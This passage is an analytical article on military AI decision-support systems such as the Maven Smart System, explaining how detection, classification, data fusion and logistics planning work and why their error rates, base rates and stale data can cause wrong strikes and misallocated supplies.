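# AI decision-support systems in military operations: awareness, planning, prediction and how they fail

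## What military decision-support systems are and what they do

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather and process information and give assessments or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these systems to find vehicles in drone video, work out which artillery unit could reach a target, plan ammunition resupply and estimate when an engine will need repair. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It combines data feeds and AI tools, and US forces use it mainly for targeting.

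Researchers have not settled on one definition of decision support. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, adopt an older, very broad one that covers any model-based procedure for processing data and judgements to help people in the chain of command with problems that have no set method of solution. They use the word "support" with some reluctance because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, and they point to many cases where the software seems to weaken it.

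### Where advice ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An AI-DSS informs a human decision, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It excludes missile guidance in the final stage of flight and the control of drone swarms because it focuses on cases where a person uses an AI system to make a decision.

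In practice, the difference between an AI-DSS and an autonomous weapon can be small. Some AI-DSS are connected to weapons, though they need not be. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the Maven Smart System automatically passes target data and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. Without that approval, the chain from sensor to gun would look much like an autonomous weapon. The quality of that one human decision therefore matters a great deal, and as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, having a person in the loop does not guarantee it.

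Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on lethal autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans.

### The decision cycle and three kinds of task

Military writers usually place these systems in the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, which has four phases called observe, orient, decide and act. In the observe phase, staff collect data, and software can sort through raw imagery, radar returns and intercepted messages. Orienting means combining this information into a coherent picture of the situation. In the decide phase, software can generate and rank courses of action, and the commander picks one. Each course of action is a proposed plan stating who does what, when and with which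 resources. Units then act, the situation changes and the cycle starts again. Errors in one phase carry over into the next. If a model mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher in the observe phase, the truck is marked as a threat on the map and then appears in a ranked list of targets.

Probasco and colleagues reviewed a sample of mostly American products and proposals and sorted what they found into three kinds of task:

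| Kind of task | What the user wants to know | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | What is where now, and what is it doing? | Mapping friendly and enemy forces; spotting odd ship movements |
| Planning and execution | What should we do, and with what? | Planning resupply across a theatre of war; choosing artillery targets and pairing them with weapons |
| Prediction | What will happen? | Forecasting when equipment will need maintenance; early warning that a state is preparing for war |

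Distinguishing awareness, planning and prediction matters because these tasks fail differently and allow different checks. An analyst who doubts a location marked on a map can often check it with another sensor the same day. Nobody can check a forecast of war against events until its date has passed, and there are few past cases to learn from. Probasco and colleagues therefore ask for extra scrutiny of predictions, except those based on well-understood physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land.

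Nadibaidze and colleagues use a different scheme, based on the form of the output: description and analysis of past data, prediction, and prescription (recommending what to do). The two schemes mostly overlap. The main difference is that Probasco and colleagues include execution, or carrying out a decision, which matters for a platform like Maven that also transmits orders.

Real products mix these categories. Probasco and colleagues name Scale AI, Palantir, Anduril and Rebellion Defense as vendors whose awareness tools also support planning or predict outcomes. One reason is that the tasks use the same data. Once the positions of all known units are in one database, a route planner or a forecasting model can use it with little extra work. Vendors also bundle components, so that results from an object detector, an anomaly detector and a recommendation algorithm appear on one screen. Large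 language models, the technology behind chatbots, blur the categories further, since a user can type "where is the enemy battalion?" and "what will it do tomorrow?" into the same box and get equally fluent answers.

Sometimes wording alone determines which kind of task a system's output belongs to. In an example from Probasco and colleagues, a system that reports a 90% chance of an uprising is making a prediction. The same system could instead report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. This is closer to awareness, and it leaves the user to judge whether the current case resembles the earlier ones.

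Some decision-support tools are narrow. For example, one computes which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. This tool is fairly easy to test because everyone knows what it is for. Probasco and colleagues therefore list scope first among three things a commander should examine, followed by data and human-machine interaction.

### One report, six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-DSS as a system that performs all of six functions: it ingests data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its information and interfaces with other military systems. The line-of-sight tool would not meet this definition. The six functions describe large platforms well because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco took the Maven Smart System as their baseline, but the broader definition is more useful for single-purpose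 tools.

Suppose that a drone films a vehicle parked beside a wood. The platform first *ingests* the video and links it to the radar tracks, intelligence reports, weather data and positions of friendly units it already holds. This is difficult because many sensors came with their own data formats. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a count of 179 separate data sources for the version that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used in 2024. Some information never reaches the platform. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data needed for ammunition resupply and the planning of air strikes sits with individual units in slides and spreadsheets, and they consider access to it a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

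Next the platform *generates* output that a person can use. A computer-vision model, trained on many labelled images to recognise objects, finds the vehicle and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. The system's later output depends on the user's role. An officer coordinating artillery for an army corps would get the likely threats, their priority and the friendly units best able to engage them, while a logistics planner using the same knowledge base would get the units most likely to run short of ammunition.

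The platform also lets users arrange their own displays and workflows. The artillery officer might build a dashboard that shows only confirmed vehicles within range. This is convenient, but the filter also determines what a busy officer never sees. A staff can set up its approval steps to run one after another or have several run in parallel.

The platform then *shares* the confirmed detection with other authorised users, after filtering it for classification, need to know and the rules on release to allies. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the Maven Smart System adjusts data access and the interface to a user's role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a US exercise in 2023.

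The commander's screen now shows the vehicle on a map, along with friendly forces. CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, in which the user selects the detected target and compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then decides whether to order the strike.

If the answer is yes, two functions remain. The platform *automates* the follow-up by writing the order in the correct format, and it *interfaces* with the system that will carry it out. Maven exchanges data directly with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the US Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Retyping is slow and causes mistakes, but it also gives a soldier a chance to notice that a coordinate looks wrong. After the strike, new sensor footage shows the effect and enters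 the system as fresh data.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think such platforms tend to grow because more data makes better AI tools possible, better tools make the data easier to use, and users then ask for more sources.

### From decision trees to Maven

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when programs relied on intricate decision trees. Developers wrote these branching series of questions by hand and gradually added more expert knowledge. Rule-based software of this kind always returns the same output for the same input. A simple example is a program that uses a formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

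In the 1980s the US military fielded the air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which contained expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Operators could switch Patriot and Aegis into a mode that engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. In that mode they fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so the same equipment could be either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting.

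Developers used to write the rules for these tools themselves. With machine learning, they instead train a model on large numbers of examples and let it extract the patterns. This lets software recognise a tank from many angles, which is very hard to put into rules, but people often struggle to follow how the model got from input to output.

Project Maven brought the change into US operations. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The immediate problem was the volume of drone video from the Middle East, which analysts watched by eye. By 2019 there were more than 4 million hours of it. By the end of 2017, Maven's algorithms were supporting intelligence units in the campaign against the Islamic State. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

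The Maven Smart System grew out of this project. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, first tested it in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well". Soldiers and engineers then improved the system in 90-day rounds tied to an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and the exercises later led to the often-repeated claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000.

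Maven then spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By early 2026 every combatant command had licences, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described the system as in use at all of them. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget.

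The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 20,000 in 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the last two figures to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who linked the latest jump to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). To help training catch up, the U.S. Army held a week of instruction for trainers in February 2026 and assigned its senior instructors to develop a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers.

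Other armed forces use or are seeking quite different decision-support systems. Ukraine uses Delta, which combines intelligence from many sources. Israel's Gospel system locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels and other structures as possible targets, and its Lavender system scores individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. China's People's Liberation Army has asked developers for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders. A Chinese firm, StarSee, offers a system that combines intelligence for commanders in real time.

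### What supporters expect

The first argument for these systems is that there is more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. Software can scan all of it and flag what an analyst should examine, including patterns that people might miss.

Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can turn work that used to take hours, sometimes days, into seconds, while humans keep the final decision on what to shoot. Supporters also expect to need fewer people, because staff used to spend so much of their time fetching data. Cukor put the split at 97% collecting and 3% analysing. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate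 systems. Software also does not need sleep or perform worse under stress, as people do.

Most of these statements come from people who built, bought or command the systems, and Cukor's percentages look more like a veteran's estimates than measurements. The claims about volume and speed are plausible, and an outsider with access could check them by timing the work and counting the staff. Those measurements would not test the claim that decisions also get better. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use, call it a presumption that AI will both accelerate and improve the decision cycle. CSIS goes further, stating that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates.

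Supporters can fairly reply that the old way of working also produced errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. Settling the matter would require comparing how often similar staffs make mistakes with and without the software, and neither CSIS nor Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer that comparison.

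## Awareness: detecting, identifying and combining reports

Situational-awareness software turns sensor readings into marks on a map, each indicating an object's type and location. Each mark depends on several inferences, any of which can be wrong, even though the mark looks like an observation.

### From image to map

In the earlier example of a drone filming a vehicle parked beside a wood, the first thing that can go wrong is the image. Fog, low sun or a dirty lens removes information that no later step can restore. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on the camera of a small unmanned boat could make the software lose the ship it was tracking.

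A model then has to detect objects, which means marking where in the image they seem to be. It can miss a vehicle or put a box around a shadow. In video, the model examines each frame separately, so it may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. When Project Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia, the detections flickered on and off for this reason. The software also flagged everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The shape of the marker mattered too, because a box left the person inside it visible, while a blob could hide something on their shoulder, such as a weapon.

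Next the model classifies the object, giving it a label such as "truck" or "rocket launcher". Many classifiers choose from a fixed list, so an unfamiliar object gets the label of whatever it most resembles. Early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. A correct label can still leave out the most important fact, such as who is in a vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a vehicle that Maven detected in Syria in 2019. A survivor said it was carrying farm workers, but the US military rejected the claim. Systems that classify people, such as Israel's Lavender, have to infer even more from indirect signs.

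The platform also has to work out which other reports concern the same vehicle. It might hold a radar track, an intercepted radio call and yesterday's satellite image from the same area. If it treats two reports about one launcher as two launchers, it overestimates the enemy's strength. If it links a farm truck to a radio signal from a command post in the wood, it misidentifies the truck as the command post. The second mistake is more dangerous for the truck's driver, because genuine evidence appears to support the false identification.

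A series of matched positions forms a track, which appears on the map as a moving symbol. Tracks can swap identities when two vehicles pass under the same trees. They also go out of date quickly. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour is almost seven kilometres away after ten minutes. The symbol may come with a confidence score, say 90%, and users need to know what the score covers. If it comes from the classifier alone, it reflects how well the vehicle's appearance fits the label, but not the chance that the position is old or that the radio signal belongs to something else.

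Small errors add up along this chain. If detection, classification, matching and location are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all four are right in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of cases. Later steps rarely correct earlier errors because they usually work with the label, not the original image. A wrong symbol can also distort how the next report is read. Once the map shows a truck beside the wood as a launcher, a second truck that stops there looks like its ammunition carrier.

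### Precision, recall and the base rate

To measure detection, testers compare the software's output with the truth and count four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a military object that the software flags, and a false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a civilian object that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a military object that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a civilian object that it rightly leaves alone. Three rates follow:

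- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of military objects that the software finds.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of civilian objects that it wrongly flags.

An operator looking at a flag needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that get flagged, so when it is 5%, the share of flags that are wrong can be much more or less than 5%.

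Suppose a search covers 10,000 objects, of which 1%, or 100, are military. With 90% recall, the software finds 90 of them and misses 10. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilian objects. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is about 15%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this software as 95% accurate because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

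The low precision comes from the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With recall and the false-positive rate held at 90% and 5%, the same software gives these results for 10,000 objects:

| Base rate | Military objects found | False alarms | Precision |
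|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

In the 1% case, precision would rise only from 15% to 17% even if the software found all 100 military objects. Reaching 90% precision would require cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold for a flag, but the software then misses more military objects.

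The other way to raise precision is to search where military objects are more common. This is part of the reasoning behind the US plans for the Pacific that Manson describes in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Her sources expect to accept less reliable recognition in a stretch of sea that commercial ships have had time to leave than in a city, but this reasoning holds only to the extent that civilian boats have actually left.

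The table also shows that a test can mislead even when it is run honestly. If half of the pictures in a test collection show military vehicles, the software's precision is 95%. On a patrol where 1% of objects are military, the same model's precision is 15%.

Calibration concerns the confidence score. In a well-calibrated system the stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right, which in symbols is

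P(correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*

for every value of *c*. Of all the detections with a score of 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Testers usually sort detections into groups with similar scores, take the gap in each group between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |share correctₖ − average scoreₖ|

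Here *n*ₖ is the number of detections in group *k* and *N* is the total. A well-calibrated system is not necessarily useful. Software that gave each of the 10,000 objects a 1% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish tanks from tractors. Calibration also depends on the base rate. A 95% score that is correct for flagged objects in the test collection, where half the objects are military, would be far too high for the same kind of flags on the patrol.

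### When conditions differ from the training data

A model's measured rates hold only for conditions like those of the test. In war it is hard to avoid distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany, taken from research on finding flooded buildings. The landscapes look so different that a model trained on Houston would not necessarily work well in the other two places. The images give a reason to expect worse performance, but they do not measure it.

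*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser that did well under perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Accuracy fell to about 25%, but the program still estimated its success rate at 90%. An operator who relied on that estimate would have had no warning of the drop. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the result does not show which of the two caused the failure.

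Sometimes a change of background alone makes detection models much less accurate. According to *Project Maven*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where the background was dense green jungle instead of dry, yellowish earth. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow, and also with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. A soldier would still recognise these as tanks, but their outlines no longer matched the training pictures. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* also lists dense foliage and decoys as obstacles, and reports that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can quickly change how the land looks.

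New equipment causes a related problem, since there may be few or no pictures of it to learn from when it first appears. An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose by changing how its vehicles look or where they park. Probasco and colleagues point out that operators can easily see some drops in performance but not others. A cloud labeled "school bus" is obvious, but missed vehicles are hard to notice because nothing on the screen marks them.

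### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Published figures for Maven's image recognition are scarce, and most are old. In its first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone. UAS Vision reported that it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates. Results from Somalia were worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections there were wrong, which means precision was below 50%. In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

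In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow (York, 2024, in *NYT*, citing Bloomberg). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026, in Military Times) gives nearly the same numbers, but for objects in general and for any bad weather or poor visibility, so it is unclear what the Pentagon measured. If the 60% is the share of tanks that Maven recognised, it is a recall figure. Neither article gives a false-positive rate, which is needed to work out how many of Maven's flags were correct.

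Livingstone still relied on these numbers in March 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon has released no newer comparison. Image-recognition models have improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven's current models probably do better, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Manson's book reports that long after the US began using Maven in Ukraine, the software still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an area of ten by ten kilometres would contain 1,000 false marks. The figure cannot be converted into a false-positive rate without knowing how many objects a typical square kilometre holds. Manson gives no percentage for ships, but she told Bateman that a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025 showed that the algorithms could "sometimes" recognise a Chinese destroyer.

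The averages don't measure speed or attention, and the software has done better than people on both. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These are selected successes, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens. But they make it plausible that people and software miss different objects, which would affect how well the two work together.

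### Skewed, stale and false inputs

A good recogniser can still contribute to a bad map if the platform receives uneven reports. Probasco and colleagues note that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces. A unit with poor communications may appear on the map where it was hours ago, and another unit may then mistake it for the enemy. A single sensor may also send so much data from one small area that both people and software give it too much weight. If a drone watches a road all day while nothing covers the valley behind it, the map shows a busy road and an empty valley. The planner needs to know that the valley looks empty because there are no reports from it, and that troops may still be there.

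The enemy also skews the data. Some forces hide better than others, so the map and the next model's training data overrepresent those that are careless or easy to see. With decoys and false signals, the enemy also chooses where false alarms appear. A convincing dummy can waste a missile or draw sensors away from the real unit. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which follows a fictional AI-assisted attack from sensor to strike, lists faulty sensors and mislabelled data as other, more ordinary causes of unreliable output.

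Outdated data is most dangerous for buildings, because they stay in the same place while their use changes. A database entry that correctly identified a barracks may remain for years after the soldiers leave. Outdated data was reportedly one cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* adds that nobody checked the latest satellite feeds. Outdated data can lead to such a strike even if no image recogniser fails, because the software can correctly retrieve the old entry, place it precisely on the map and match it with a weapon.

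Simple devices can also produce false inputs. Manson recounts that in 2001, US forces in Afghanistan were using a machine to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When it came back on, the coordinates had reset to the machine's own position, and the missile hit the Americans who had requested the strike. A platform that forwards coordinates automatically would forward these too, unless someone had programmed it to check for targets that coincide with friendly troops.

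### When combining sources helps

The standard answer to unreliable reports is data fusion, which combines several sensors and sources into one picture. For example, suppose a second sensor examines the same 10,000 objects, also with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the platform shows an object as military only if both sensors flag it. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 military objects and about 25 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Precision rises from 15% to 77%, but the platform misses nine more military objects.

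Independence here means that, for an object of a given kind, a mistake by one sensor makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The gain shrinks quickly when this is false. If half of the civilian objects that fool the first sensor also fool the second, about 248 false alarms remain and precision is 25%. If the second sensor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 15%, but the screen would still show two sources in agreement, which would give an operator some reason to feel surer than before.

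Reports often share errors. Two cameras lose contrast in the same fog, and two models trained on the same pictures tend to confuse the same vehicles. Successive frames of one video also share errors, since a rock that looks like a building in one frame will look like one in the next. A single report can also reach the platform twice, first from the unit that made it and then in an intelligence summary that repeats it without naming the source. A camera and a radio receiver are less likely to share errors, because fog does not affect radio the way it affects a lens, but an enemy can fool both by putting a transmitter inside a dummy vehicle.

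A platform could instead show every object that either sensor flags. With independent errors, it would find 99 of the 100 military objects but also show about 965 false alarms, and precision would fall to 9%. Whether more sensors improve the map therefore depends on the rule for combining their reports. A staff that fears missing an air-defence launcher may reasonably choose a different rule from a staff picking targets near a town.

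The same reasoning applies to an analyst and an algorithm working together. If the 2024 figures are recall rates, soldiers missed 16% of tanks and Maven missed 40%. If those misses were independent, only about 6% of the tanks would go undetected. This works only if the analyst searches the whole image. An analyst who looks only inside the boxes the software drew can reject false alarms but will miss whatever the software missed.

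### Remedies and their limits

Probasco and colleagues recommend testing systems under different operating conditions and telling users where they perform well and poorly. CSET also advises certifying units regularly and sharing performance data with specialists who can check it. Local tests are difficult in practice. Checking a sample of flags against other evidence gives an estimate of precision. To estimate recall, someone must also search imagery in which the software flagged nothing, which is work the software was meant to save. Testing takes longer when targets are rare, because a stable rate requires enough of them, and conditions may change before the results are in.

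Retraining has a better record. Results in the 2017 trial improved within days, and in early 2022 the US team in Europe gathered new satellite images of the Russian column outside Kyiv and had contractors retrain the models overnight. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that retraining is possible for classifiers in particular, since people can in principle check an identification and correct the model if it was wrong. But retraining needs a lot of data. One algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the project reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. When the team wanted a model for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft erased their hard drives after every mission. Retraining also comes after the first failures, at least for conditions nobody foresaw, and the new model needs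 its own test because improving it on snow can make it worse on mud.

Reports can also become outdated, and date stamps help users notice this. A stamp is useful only if it records when someone last observed the object, because importing an old entry into a database can give it today's date. The platform could fade old symbols, or block a building from being passed forward as a possible target until someone has checked a recent image. A date doesn't show whether a report was ever true, or how old is too old. A week-old report may be fine for a bridge but useless for a mobile launcher.

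The last remedy is to display uncertainty, for example as a confidence score or a circle around an estimated position. This helps only if the numbers are accurate, and the Air Force test shows how wrong they can be in new conditions. A local track record would be harder to misread. If an operator learns that analysts have confirmed three of the last 20 such detections in the district, that figure reflects both the base rate and the effect of local terrain. However, someone has to keep checking a sample of detections to maintain the record, and 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

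## Planning: allocating resources and proposing courses of action

Planning software helps military staffs allocate resources and generate courses of action. Allocation divides known resources among known jobs, such as trucks among units that need ammunition. Course-of-action generation works out what the jobs should be. Allocation has a stated measure of success, so software can often find the best answer to the problem as entered, but courses of action rarely have one agreed measure, so people have to judge them.

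### Allocation as an optimisation problem

In an optimisation problem, software looks for the choice that scores best on a measure, called the objective, while staying within limits, called constraints. Suppose a supply officer has six trucks, each of which can carry 100 shells on one trip tonight. Three artillery batteries each expect to fire 500 shells tomorrow, and each has reported its stock.

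| Battery | Forecast need | Reported stock | Gap | Trucks in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 2 |
| B | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 500 | 200 | 300 | 3 |

The officer wants the worst-off battery to be as well supplied as possible. If battery *i* needs *d*ᵢ shells, reports a stock of *s*ᵢ and receives *x*ᵢ trucks, the problem is to

minimise the largest of (*d*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ − 100*x*ᵢ), counting a surplus as zero,

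subject to *x*_A + *x*_B + *x*_C ≤ 6, in whole trucks.

The plan in the table is the only one that leaves no shortfall anywhere. There are only 28 ways to send out all six trucks, so a computer could try each one. Real problems have far too many combinations for that, so solvers rule out whole groups of plans at once by showing that even the best plan in a group could not beat one they have already found. They can then prove that a plan is the best without examining every other plan, but the proof holds only for the numbers someone entered.

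Now suppose battery B filed its report before firing 300 shells last evening, so it actually has 100. The "best" plan sends it one truck. B then has 200 shells for a 500-shell day, while A and C have everything they need. With the correct report, the software would have sent one truck to A, three to B and two to C, and each battery would have had 400 shells. The solver worked correctly in both cases. One wrong number did so much harm because the plan, as efficient plans do, left no trucks spare.

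The choice of objective also matters. With the true stocks, both plans leave the three batteries 300 shells short in total. Software set to minimise the total shortfall would rate the plans equally, even though one nearly disarms a battery. How to share out a shortage is a command decision, but planning software can make it a setting that few users see.

An officer who doubts B's report can include in the calculation the probability *p* that it is out of date. Under the original plan, the largest shortfall is 300 shells if the report is out of date and zero otherwise, so the expected figure is 300*p*. Sending three trucks to B makes the largest shortfall 100 shells either way, so the original plan is better on average if *p* is below one in three. At *p* = 20%, the original plan's expected shortfall is 60 shells. A radio call to B before the trucks leave would cut this to 20, because the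 officer could then pick the right plan in each case.

*Scenario Predict-then-Optimize for Data-Driven Online Inventory Routing* (2024), which deals with stock deliveries for retailers, applies the same idea to demand forecasts. A plan based on a single forecast ignores the forecast's errors and fits it too closely. Its method generates several demand scenarios and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost across them. This protects only against uncertainty that someone has entered into the system, so if the platform stores B's 400 shells as a fact, every scenario will contain the same mistake.

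Hedging matters more when supplies have to travel further. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial based on disaster relief, assumes that forecast errors grow the further ahead planners look. Planners can hold a short delivery until they have a later forecast, as the officer can hold the six trucks until the evening's stock reports arrive. But they have to send supplies from another continent, such as a shipload of shells, while the uncertainty is still large.

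### Ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) worked through two real allocation problems. The time savings they give are expectations, because the systems they propose do not exist yet.

To resupply US Army artillery, the staff forecasts needs from the planned targets and the enemy situation, collects stock reports from the firing units, writes the ammunition order and plans the deliveries. Maven already holds the planned targets. The stock reports, called LOGSTATs, list a unit's current stock, its rate of use and its expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours. They have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so an error like battery B's is realistic. An Army software project called LOG TAK is meant to improve them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that, with good reports and a live map of usable routes, Maven could keep a draft order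 constantly up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. Staff could use the time saved to react faster or compare more options.

Planning air strikes is a much larger problem. One cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and each needs a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, and often escorts, jamming and refuelling. The US process has some overlapping stages and takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

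| Stage | Hours before the flights | Main product | What Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Directive for air operations | Not examined |
| Target development and nomination | 60–36 | Prioritised target list | High value: one current list for everyone |
| Weaponeering (choosing weapons and aircraft for each target) | 48–18, together with allocation | Inputs to the air battle plan | Gathering information only |
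| Allocation | 48–18, together with weaponeering | Master air attack plan | High value: scheduling algorithms |
| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Air tasking order | High value: automatic drafting |

They think allocation suits software because parcel companies solve a similar problem every day. They expect the work to take a few hours, including review, instead of the current 12 to 18. Flexibility might be the greater gain. The target list locks 36 hours before the flights because a late addition takes an aircraft from another mission, which then needs a replacement, and so on. One of the two saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a couple of dozen newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. Software could quickly trace the chain of changes and offer planners a choice of fixes.

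The comparison with parcel delivery has limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack. The parts of an air plan also depend on each other more than parcel deliveries do. When a delivery van breaks down, its own parcels are late, but the loss of one refuelling aircraft can stop every strike that relied on it.

Even so, they see access to data on the military's own forces as a bigger obstacle than the software. In one of their examples, a target requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. But it has no way to check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, because the squadron keeps those records itself, so someone has to call and ask. Transport companies, depots and ground crews also keep such records, and often treat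 them as local administrative data.

Data owners are understandably reluctant to share, because they worry that outsiders will misread their data or find errors in it. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in January 2026. Progress has been good on sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but slow on sharing data about ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilot qualifications.

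Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ranked the obstacles by judgement, drawing on visits, interviews and documents. Their ranking is plausible, since commercial schedulers work at a similar scale, but nobody can test it until someone builds one of these systems. Access alone would not have saved battery B, though, because the report the software had from B was wrong.

### From a commander's intent to ranked options

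Someone has to list the jobs to be done before resources can be allocated to them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis and a decision.

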